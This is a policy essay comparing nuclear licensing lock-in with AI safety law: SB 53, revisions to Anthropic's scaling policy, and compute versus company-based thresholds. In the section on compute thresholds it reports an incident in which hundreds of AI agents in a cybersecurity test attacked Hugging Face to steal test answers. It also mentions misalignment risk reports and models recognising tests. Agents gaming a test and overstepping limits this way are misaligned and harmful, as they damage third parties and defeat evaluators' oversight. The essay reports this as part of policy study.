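| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | Sodium | March 2026 | 22 months, of which the technical review took under 18 |
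| Long Mott, Texas | Helium | November 2026 | On an 18-month schedule |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (for comparison) | Ordinary water | 2026 | 14 months |

Kairos Power's Hermes was the first reactor without water cooling to win American approval in more than 50 years. POWER Magazine reports the length of its review, and *NRC approves construction of first electricity producing Gen IV reactor* gives the figure for its successor. TerraPower filed its application for Kemmerer in March 2024, and the formal review began that May (NRC, 2026). The light-water comparison comes from another NRC (2026) announcement, about a small reactor for the Tennessee Valley Authority.

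The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* (2026) notes that TerraPower received its permit for Kemmerer under Part 50. The developers of Long Mott applied in March 2025, more than a year before anyone could file under Part 53. The old rules, with exemptions and some newer guidance, were therefore flexible enough for the NRC to approve a salt-cooled, a sodium-cooled and a helium-cooled reactor. Approval took a few months longer for Long Mott than for the light-water plant at Clinch River, and eight months longer for Kemmerer, which are small differences for projects that last a decade or more.

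These figures probably understate the burden. Kairos had been talking to the regulator since 2018, three years before its formal review started, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC approves Hermes construction permit*. The figures also leave out designers who looked at the rules and never applied. They cover only construction permits, and each plant still needs a separate operating licence, for which the developer has to defend the finished design. The most recent reviews also took place under strong political pressure to be quick, so they are a poor guide to how the same rules worked in 1995.

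### Cost, fuel and Fort St. Vrain

The rival explanation is that other reactors failed for commercial and technical reasons. The best American case for it is Fort St. Vrain, a 330-megawatt helium-cooled plant in Colorado. The Atomic Energy Commission approved its construction in 1968 and licensed it to operate in 1973, so regulators did not block it, but it ran poorly. Water used to lubricate the bearings of the helium circulators repeatedly leaked into the reactor and corroded components, and control rods stuck. The plant entered commercial service only in 1979 and closed ten years later, having produced about 15 percent of the electricity it could have made at full power.

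In the early 1970s, when the general design criteria were already in force, several utilities ordered larger gas-cooled plants from the same supplier. All of those orders had collapsed by the middle of the decade, as construction costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed.

Some countries that were not subject to Part 50 also chose light-water reactors. Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors under their own regulators, but France switched to light water in 1969, and Britain chose it for Sizewell B in the 1980s. American influence and prices contributed to these decisions, but American licensing rules did not. Canada kept its heavy-water design and ran it successfully for decades, partly because it had built up the industry to support it.

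Fuel has been an obstacle too. Many of the new designs need uranium enriched to 5 to 20 percent, while light-water plants use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. Russia was the only commercial supplier of the more enriched fuel when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. That December, TerraPower announced a delay of at least two years at its Kemmerer plant because it could no longer buy the fuel from Russia. Nuclear News reports in *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) that construction has begun.

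A construction permit does not guarantee that a plant will be built. Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, has not decided whether to build it and expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. A Dow executive said the company would judge the project on "competitiveness, execution readiness, and capital affordability", according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

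A defender of Cowan could answer that the differences in cost and operating record resulted from light-water reactors' early lead. Fort St. Vrain's leaking bearings are the sort of fault that a manufacturer fixes in the second or third plant, but neither was built. Light-water reactors had early faults too, but the Navy and the turnkey plants' manufacturers paid for much of the learning. I find no good way to separate the two explanations, neither of which makes licensing the main cause. Both may be true, since low adoption can keep a technology expensive, which discourages further adoption.

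The rules are a better candidate for lock-in than the reactors, but their history looks more like a slow response to weak demand. The NRC issued its first policy statement on advanced reactors in 1986, so it had known about the problem for forty years when Part 53 took effect. For most of that time, hardly anyone was applying to build any reactor, let alone a different type, and a full rewrite might not have been worth the effort. Once Congress and a group of well-funded companies wanted a new rule, they got one in seven years. The delay hurt the few designers who came early, because they had to argue for exemptions one at a time.

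### From reactors to AI models

Some of this applies to AI law. Officials in both fields wrote rules around the technology they had, and the nuclear case shows how such rules can miss hazards specific to later designs. Part 52 suggests that a reform statute that borrows its definitions from an older law may keep that law's assumptions. The general design criteria offer a useful precaution, since they bind only the kind of plant that regulators understood at the time and leave designers of other plants to justify their own criteria.

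The physical side of the analogy is weak. Dow wants Long Mott to supply its site for 60 years, and operators don't replace a reactor just because a better one has come out. AI developers replace models within months and can rewrite their frameworks as often as they like. Much less money is therefore tied up in any particular version of the 2023–2024 design, which should make it easier to abandon. But seven years, a small part of a reactor's life, is more than twice as long as AI safety frameworks have existed, so a repair at the NRC's pace would arrive after developers had replaced their models many times.

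An outdated rule would also have a different effect in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor developer needs permission to build, so a badly fitting rule causes delays and raises its costs, which gave companies such as TerraPower good reason to press for change. California's SB 53 requires no such permission, so a developer with a better way of checking its models can start using it immediately, whatever the statute requires. The problem would be a developer that keeps using an outdated test because it is cheap to run and easy to pass. The bad fit in nuclear regulation hurt companies with lawyers and investors, whereas an outdated AI test would mostly hurt members of the public, who may not find out that it has stopped working until something goes wrong.

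## How much do the laws leave to the developer's own judgment?

California's SB 53 lets a developer keep using an outdated test as long as its own safety framework permits it. The law requires a large developer to follow the framework it has written but sets no minimum for what the framework must achieve, so the developer can drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version.

### The duty, step by step

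AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, contains the text of the law. The law requires the framework to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

Requiring a developer to describe its approach is weaker than requiring it to achieve a result. For example, a developer has to explain how it uses outside assessors, but it may simply say that it seldom uses them. The statute also sets no thresholds of its own and refers instead to those "used by the large frontier developer".

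Suppose a company commits in its framework to run a laboratory test for biological risk every six months, then skips one. Only the attorney general can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the framework duty covers. If the company instead changes the interval to twelve months before missing a test, it has committed no violation. It must publish its justification for the change, but nobody has to accept it.

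A few rules limit such changes. The new version must still cover all ten subjects, and the company must review it at least once a year. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. Employees who work on these risks can report violations, and the company may not retaliate. These rules make it risky for a company to ignore its framework secretly or lie about why it changed it, but they don't stop the company from openly lowering its standards and giving an honest reason.

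Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company could lawfully announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. That probably goes a little too far, because the statute defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the attorney general could argue that an announcement of inaction isn't one. A very thin set of protocols would be much harder to challenge. ARI also points out that a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it unless the company's own framework says so.

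ARI contrasted California's law with the bill that New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York later amended its act to match California's. Illinois has since added mandatory audits, but the auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a weak framework will make the audit easier to pass.

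### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a developer revising its own commitments, but it is not the document that California enforces. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework because, it says, the law defines catastrophic risk differently. Whatever the reason, SB 53 gives every company an incentive to keep its more ambitious promises out of the compliance document, because the penalty for breaking a promise applies only there. The ban on misleading statements would presumably still cover the voluntary policy.

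Most of the changes Anthropic made to the policy would also be lawful in a compliance framework. The first version, for instance, called for testing every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and the second version extended the interval to six months. The company had found that teams were sacrificing test quality to meet the shorter interval. Under SB 53, finishing three days late would have been a violation, but extending the interval to six months would have been legal.

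Two revisions in 2025 also removed or narrowed commitments. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. In May, the same month it first put its new security standard into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. It reasoned that the biological threat involved large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than through theft by an employee.

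Anthropic changed its policy substantially on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. Earlier versions described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 removed that language, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic also stopped promising security strong enough to keep state-backed thieves from taking its model weights. It instead recommended that standard, level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

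Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one past its threshold for automating AI research. It says it will hold back development and deployment as needed if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also says that if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will hold back as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

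In return, version 3.0 introduced two kinds of public document. A risk report, due every three to six months, covers all of the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. It must explain how a model might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and why the company thinks it is right to go ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's goals. The company calls them ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments.

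One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was to build an internal system that found ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. The goal is more concrete than anything SB 53 requires, but Anthropic set it, ran the comparison and judged the result.

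### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. RAND had described the highest level of security on its scale as "currently not possible", and the federal government had done little about AI safety. Anthropic's tests had also been less informative than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

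Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. One of his main reasons was that the old policy put pressure on the company's judgment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to meet requirements it thought unachievable or stop, so it was under great pressure to conclude that no model had. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure himself, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions. He also thought commitments motivate people best when they are difficult but possible, and that the higher safety levels were neither close to possible nor specific enough to guide anyone's work.

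Karnofsky's argument about pressure has implications beyond those he drew. The problem arises because the company that runs the test also suffers the consequences of a bad result. Anthropic's solution was to make those consequences less severe for itself. Another solution would be to let an outside party decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, but a company cannot fully arrange that alone, because it can always end the arrangement.

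Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, partly because the policy had always contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. The policy's second version widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought it better to admit the limits openly than to keep a promise the company would not honour. They also valued the risk reports, especially the information on models used only inside the company.

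They still worried that a report admitting to unacceptable risk and then justifying going ahead would alarm the public and governments less than a pause would. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and independent review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

Other critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Some had relied on it and saw the change as breaking it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but thought nobody should have treated a first attempt as permanent. Both positions are reasonable, and together they show that a voluntary commitment settles little if the company can revise it whenever it thinks best, because outsiders still have to trust the company's judgment.

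Other developers have also made their safeguards depend partly on competitors. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

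### A threshold that kept moving

Much can depend on how a company defines a threshold, such as the one for automated AI research. Anthropic cares about this threshold because a model that greatly speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

| Version | Definition of the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and one that could dramatically accelerate AI progress |
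| 3.0, February 2026 | One level: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified to mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, as opposed to doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Clarified to exclude steady or slowing progress, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI |

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double speed, a year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain. Under the July version, the threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

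Anthropic removed the lower of the two original levels at a convenient time. On 10 February 2026, it announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached that level, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". If a model had reached the level, the company would have had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the level and the obligation. The timing has an innocent explanation, since Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 anyway. But an outsider cannot tell whether a threshold moved because the company learned something or because a model was about to cross it.

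In November, METR, an outside reviewer, disagreed with Anthropic about the remaining threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. According to a document published the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

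The order of events suggests that access to private data lets an outsider challenge a company's conclusion in a way that a published framework alone would not, though it doesn't prove that METR's review changed Anthropic's mind. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and a designated safety officer still make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

The old policy was generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves at roughly this threshold, or a pause until Anthropic had it. The new one requires neither. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company thus paused at least its public releases after dropping its promise to pause, which counts against the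 view that a developer free to choose will always choose the easier course. But Anthropic can end the pause when it likes, and SB 53 would not oblige a competitor in the same position to do anything similar.

### Who has to prove what?

The oldest objection to building laws on these frameworks is that they put the burden of proof in the wrong place. In 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first policy, a critic warned in an online discussion that governments might lock in this mistake. Under that policy, a developer could keep building larger models until an auditor showed clear signs of danger, whereas in other high-risk industries the company usually has to show that its product is safe. TerraPower, for example, had to satisfy the regulator that its Wyoming reactor would be safe before it could start building it.

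A defender of the policies conceded that the burden of proof should probably fall on the developer. But the defender argued that evidence that a larger model is safe may come only from building it, so a rule that demanded the evidence first would prevent anyone from getting it. The defender also worried that legislators who changed the burden for the wrong reasons might lock in a different mistake. It was possible to support both voluntary policies and regulation. The post *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by someone who had helped refine the idea, argued that good policies could reduce risk dramatically but were no substitute for law.

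The difficulty is real for training, but it is much less serious for release or extensive use inside the company, because by then the model exists and the developer can test it privately. A law could therefore let a developer train a model under strict security and still require the developer to make the case that the model is safe before releasing it or using it extensively.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it now is for biological risk. A model with ambiguous test results needs no extra safeguards if somebody has to prove it dangerous, but it can't be released without them if the developer has to prove it safe. In 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards without waiting for proof that its model was dangerous. A law that put the burden on developers would have required all of them to do the same. Under such a law, though, a long trial could keep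 a useful and harmless model off the market until it was obsolete.

SB 53 turned out weaker than the critic feared. The critic imagined a regulator who could stop a developer after proving that its model was dangerous. California's attorney general can win a case by proving that a company broke its framework, made a misleading statement, or failed to publish or report something the law requires. Proving that a model is dangerous isn't enough, and the penalty is a fine.

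Anthropic's position has moved closer to the critic's. Since October 2024, its policy has treated good results on a fixed list of tests as insufficient and has called for a positive case that a model is far from the thresholds. Version 3.4 recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe. It adds that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

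Engineers in older industries call such an argument a safety case, meaning a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. SB 53 allows developers to make this kind of argument but doesn't require it, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for judging whether the argument succeeds.

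### Flexible contents, fixed judge

There is a good case for letting developers decide what their frameworks contain. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required testers to use 1 percent of a model's training compute on drawing out its abilities, and to keep a sixfold safety buffer between the models they had tested and the point of danger. The company removed both rules within about a year, having found that such methods go out of date and that nobody could predict the size of the buffer with confidence. If California had copied that policy into law, which Anthropic's chief executive had asked governments not to do, developers might still be following rules that Anthropic itself had abandoned. As it is, a company can replace fixed safety levels with reasoned arguments and regular reports without a legislative vote.

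The weakness is that companies can revise everything except who has the final say. Anthropic has kept the decision to go ahead inside the company through all nine versions of its policy. A developer can invite METR to review its work, but only the legislature can give California the power to reject its framework. The need for an outside judge grows as the tests get worse, because when a result is unclear and depends on subjective assessment, the person making the assessment effectively decides whether the model is safe enough. Of the two considerations, this weakness seems more important for lock-in, because the flexible part of the law does not fix it.

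Legislators can keep methods flexible and still have an outside judge. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for a federal law, keeps the company-written framework but has a regulator set minimum standards for it on a fixed cycle. Companies contribute evidence about what works, though the regulator may demand more than they already do. Examiners then check separately whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the standards. Accredited private firms could eventually help with the first check, but the government would always make the second judgment. If people disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work on the model stops until they resolve it, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

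The blueprint has a lock-in problem of its own. Its standards can't fall below a level already set, and a regulator can add dangers to the list but not remove them. This would stop a company or a friendly administration from weakening the rules, but it could also preserve mistakes. A regulator that had made quarterly testing the minimum in 2023 might have struggled to change it to every six months, even though Anthropic found that tests were better when done less often. ARI would allow looser technical requirements as long as the margin of safety doesn't shrink. That is sensible in principle, but the regulator would have to measure the margin, which the companies can't yet do reliably. The blueprint would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would limit how long mistakes could last.

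It is also unclear who could do the judging. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations for reviewing its risk reports, and ARI finds no healthy market in independent verification, so it would start with government examiners. Those examiners would need enough expertise to challenge a developer about its own model. A weak regulator might approve poor arguments and give them authority they would otherwise lack. Legislators could require outside review in place of self-judgment, but nobody has yet shown that it would work better.

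At least one developer, Anthropic, no longer defends the existing arrangement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes federal legislation that would require testing and auditing, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and limit the speed of AI development. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow some of these principles, but until a legislature acts, the company can revise those steps as easily as it revised its promise to pause.

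## Should the rules apply to each model or to the company that builds it?

California's SB 53 ties most of a developer's duties to its "frontier models", which the law defines by training compute. This is a model-based rule, because it applies based on properties of a particular model. An entity-based rule applies based on properties of the company, such as its research spending, so the duties can extend to anything the company does that might cause a catastrophe. The early frameworks assessed single models, and legislators mostly kept that approach. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below California's compute threshold.

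### Why training compute ages badly

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Ball and Ramakrishnan, makes the fullest argument for applying the rules to companies. The Carnegie Endowment published it in July 2025, shortly before SB 53 became law. The paper uses the example of California's vetoed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill's supporters used that number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after OpenAI's GPT-4, though no research suggested that models become especially dangerous at that size. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on rough proxies, but they think this one will keep getting worse.

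Training compute is a good proxy for a model's capability only if it is the main source of that capability. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and usually does better when given more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Computing power used at run time doesn't count towards a training threshold, so a developer can make a model more capable by running it for longer on each question without changing its legal status.

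Training compute has also become harder to count. When legislators first proposed these thresholds, about 99 percent of it went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers thought later stages such as reinforcement learning took 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to rise. Legislators must now decide whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data, restart a failed run, or conduct an experiment that added nothing. They must also decide whether all the compute used to run a model counts as training if the model keeps learning while customers use it, and whether a smaller model is covered if it uses a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. Legislators could answer each of these questions, but their answers might vary by state, and developers would have reason to look for the answer that kept them just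 below the threshold.

A fixed threshold also errs in both directions. As companies spend more on computing power, ordinary models pass it, and regulators have to use their limited time on systems well behind the frontier. Smaller models with dangerous abilities stay below it. Raising the threshold excludes more of the ordinary models, but it also lets more of the dangerous ones escape the rules.

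Legislators could avoid proxies by making the dangerous abilities themselves trigger legal duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this because a developer could then stay outside the law by not looking for those abilities. They add that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to detect.

### Dangers that no single model explains

Even a perfect measure of each model would miss dangers that come from the developer's conduct. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it and trains its own models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such failures.

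Other dangers come from combining models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a highly capable autonomous agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Each could look acceptable when assessed alone, but together they might be dangerous. The same goes for systems in which many small models divide up a task.

Some who favor applying the rules to the company compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, which makes sense because a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier when its maker gets careless. But a bank's failure can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous, which is why many banking rules apply to the bank as a whole. An AI company keeps updating its models, running them on its own computers and defending them against new attacks,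 so its products are more like a bank's than a drug maker's.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest covering any individual or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Their sample text defines this research as work on broadly trained models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning across many domains. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine spending with a model threshold.

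Regulating the company would also change its duties. A model-based law usually requires a report on each new model, which raises the question of what counts as new when developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in everything it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or create a serious risk.

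An entity-based trigger removes the need to define a new model, but someone still has to decide whether a capability gain is "substantial". Unless the law provides otherwise, the company will make that decision. The trigger therefore does not by itself limit a developer's power to judge its own safeguards.

### Who the enacted laws cover

SB 53 combines the two kinds of rule. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces its definitions:

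- **Frontier model.** A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.
- **Frontier developer.** Anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model.
- **Large frontier developer.** A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

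All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the National Law Review explains. The rules on incident reports and retaliation also apply to all of them. Most other duties apply only to large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These include the framework, the risk assessments in release reports, and regular summaries sent to the state about risks from internal use.

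The revenue test measures how much a company sells, not how much frontier research it does. Suppose a start-up has raised $5 billion and spent most of it on training a very large model, but has no product yet. SB 53 would not require the start-up to have a framework, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it in full.

New York and Illinois define coverage in much the same way. Illinois's auditors check compliance with the framework, so a model that the framework doesn't cover is likely to go unaudited too.

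The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and has no revenue test. A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer may argue that it is an exception. The developer's duties depend on the model's status, even if the developer meets them through a company-wide framework under the Code of Practice.

The EU and California also appear to count training compute differently, as Ball and Ramakrishnan feared. A recital in the AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data in a model's total. California's definition lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a small one, the small model's total could therefore be much higher under the EU's rules than under California's.

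### What happens when the best models fall below the line?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, many took considerably fewer, and the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages.

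SB 53 can still cover Anthropic, because a company is a frontier developer if it has ever trained a frontier model, or started to. One large model is enough, even if the company has since retired it. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, which would fit Kaplan's "most". Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 also suggests that the company considers itself covered.

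Most of the duties, however, concern frontier models. A company like Anthropic could have one model above the threshold and then release a more capable one that took only 8 × 10^25 operations to train.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Effect on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | The company still needs a framework, but it need not cover this model |
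| Publish a report at release | All frontier developers | No report required |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The summaries may leave this model out |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Reporting is voluntary |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | The company is still bound, though a claim about this model alone might escape |
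| Protect employees who report dangers | All frontier developers | The company still owes this protection |

SB 53 deliberately leaves a gap in incident reporting. It encourages frontier developers to report critical incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to. The legislature presumably expected those models to be less capable, which is no longer a safe assumption.

If a second company released an equally capable model, also trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and had never trained a larger one, it would have no duties under SB 53. The two companies would pose much the same danger, but only the first would have to keep a framework and give its employees the law's protection.

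More efficient training will probably widen these gaps. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, which is close to the European threshold. The largest training runs will also grow, so some models will still be above California's threshold, but the threshold will become less and less useful for identifying dangerous models.

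Continual updating creates the opposite problem. California adds later training to a model's total, so our model at 8 × 10^25 would cross the threshold after another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, even if they were spread over a dozen small updates. The last update might barely change what the model can do, but it would trigger the release report requirement if it counted as a substantial modification. However, this rule does stop developers from staying below the threshold by splitting one large training run into several stages.

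When many agents act together, the total training compute of any one model may be a poor measure of the risk. In 2026, OpenAI gave a large number of AI agents a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, around 1,200 of the agents found a message board, and 700 joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers. A state official told a legislative hearing that August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The official probably meant the seriousness of the harm, not training compute. Even so, part of the danger came from hundreds of agents acting together, and a report on the underlying model could easily have left that out.

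### The case for counting operations

One advantage of compute thresholds is that a developer knows early whether the law will apply, because it can estimate before a training run how many operations the run will take. Research spending is harder to classify. A company that uses the same engineers and chips for research and for serving customers would have to divide their cost between the two uses, and its accountants would have some freedom in how to do it.

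Outsiders can't easily check how much computing power a company used to train a model. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high, so people who followed Anthropic closely could have believed that a model was covered by the rules when it wasn't. A company's revenue is easier to verify, especially if the company publishes audited accounts.

Model thresholds also spare large companies that do no frontier work, such as supermarket chains, which a revenue test alone would cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid this by counting only spending on advanced AI research, but their definition depends on what the research aims to achieve. A bank that spent $1 billion adapting other companies' models could argue with a regulator for months about whether it was covered. Under SB 53, the bank would only have to show that it had never begun training a model large enough to meet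 the threshold.

Some developers might try to avoid a spending test by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious, and that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. SB 53 already does something similar by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

A harder problem for the entity-based approach is that dangerous capabilities may spread to small companies. If a firm that spends $50 million a year can build a model that helps novices make biological weapons, a $1 billion trigger will miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might then be inadequate and that they have no very good answer. But they argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose dangers that others did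 not. California's legislature also found in SB 53 (text archived by ETO AGORA) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

A lower compute threshold would catch more of those models, but also many harmless ones. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that set the threshold at 10^25 operations and that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He supported some of its ideas if they applied only to true frontier companies. His concern about start-ups is reasonable, but Kaplan's figures make it hard to defend 10^26 as the point where the frontier begins.

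Other measurements of a model don't solve the problem either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan, who was responding to this proposal, considers loss an excellent research tool, but it doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A legal threshold based on loss alone would therefore miss much of what a model learns about solving scientific problems and writing code. Like compute, loss is probably more useful as one warning sign among several than as the legal threshold.

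### Lock-in, or a change already under way?

SB 53 came to combine model and company rules through bargaining over whom to exempt. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the existing compute threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups. By September, after opponents objected, the bill had been amended to raise the revenue threshold to $500 million and exclude models below the compute threshold, according to the committee's later analysis (2025). The revenue test therefore narrowed the law rather than extending it to dangers that arise from the company as a whole.

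Ball and Ramakrishnan had already published their alternative, but that doesn't make SB 53 a case of lock-in. Few people outside the companies knew how much computing power the leading models used, and a cautious legislator could reasonably have preferred a numerical threshold to an untested definition of AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan also wrote that a law with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 partly fits this description, since it requires frameworks to cover matters such as internal governance and the security of model weights, but it ties even these requirements to frontier models.

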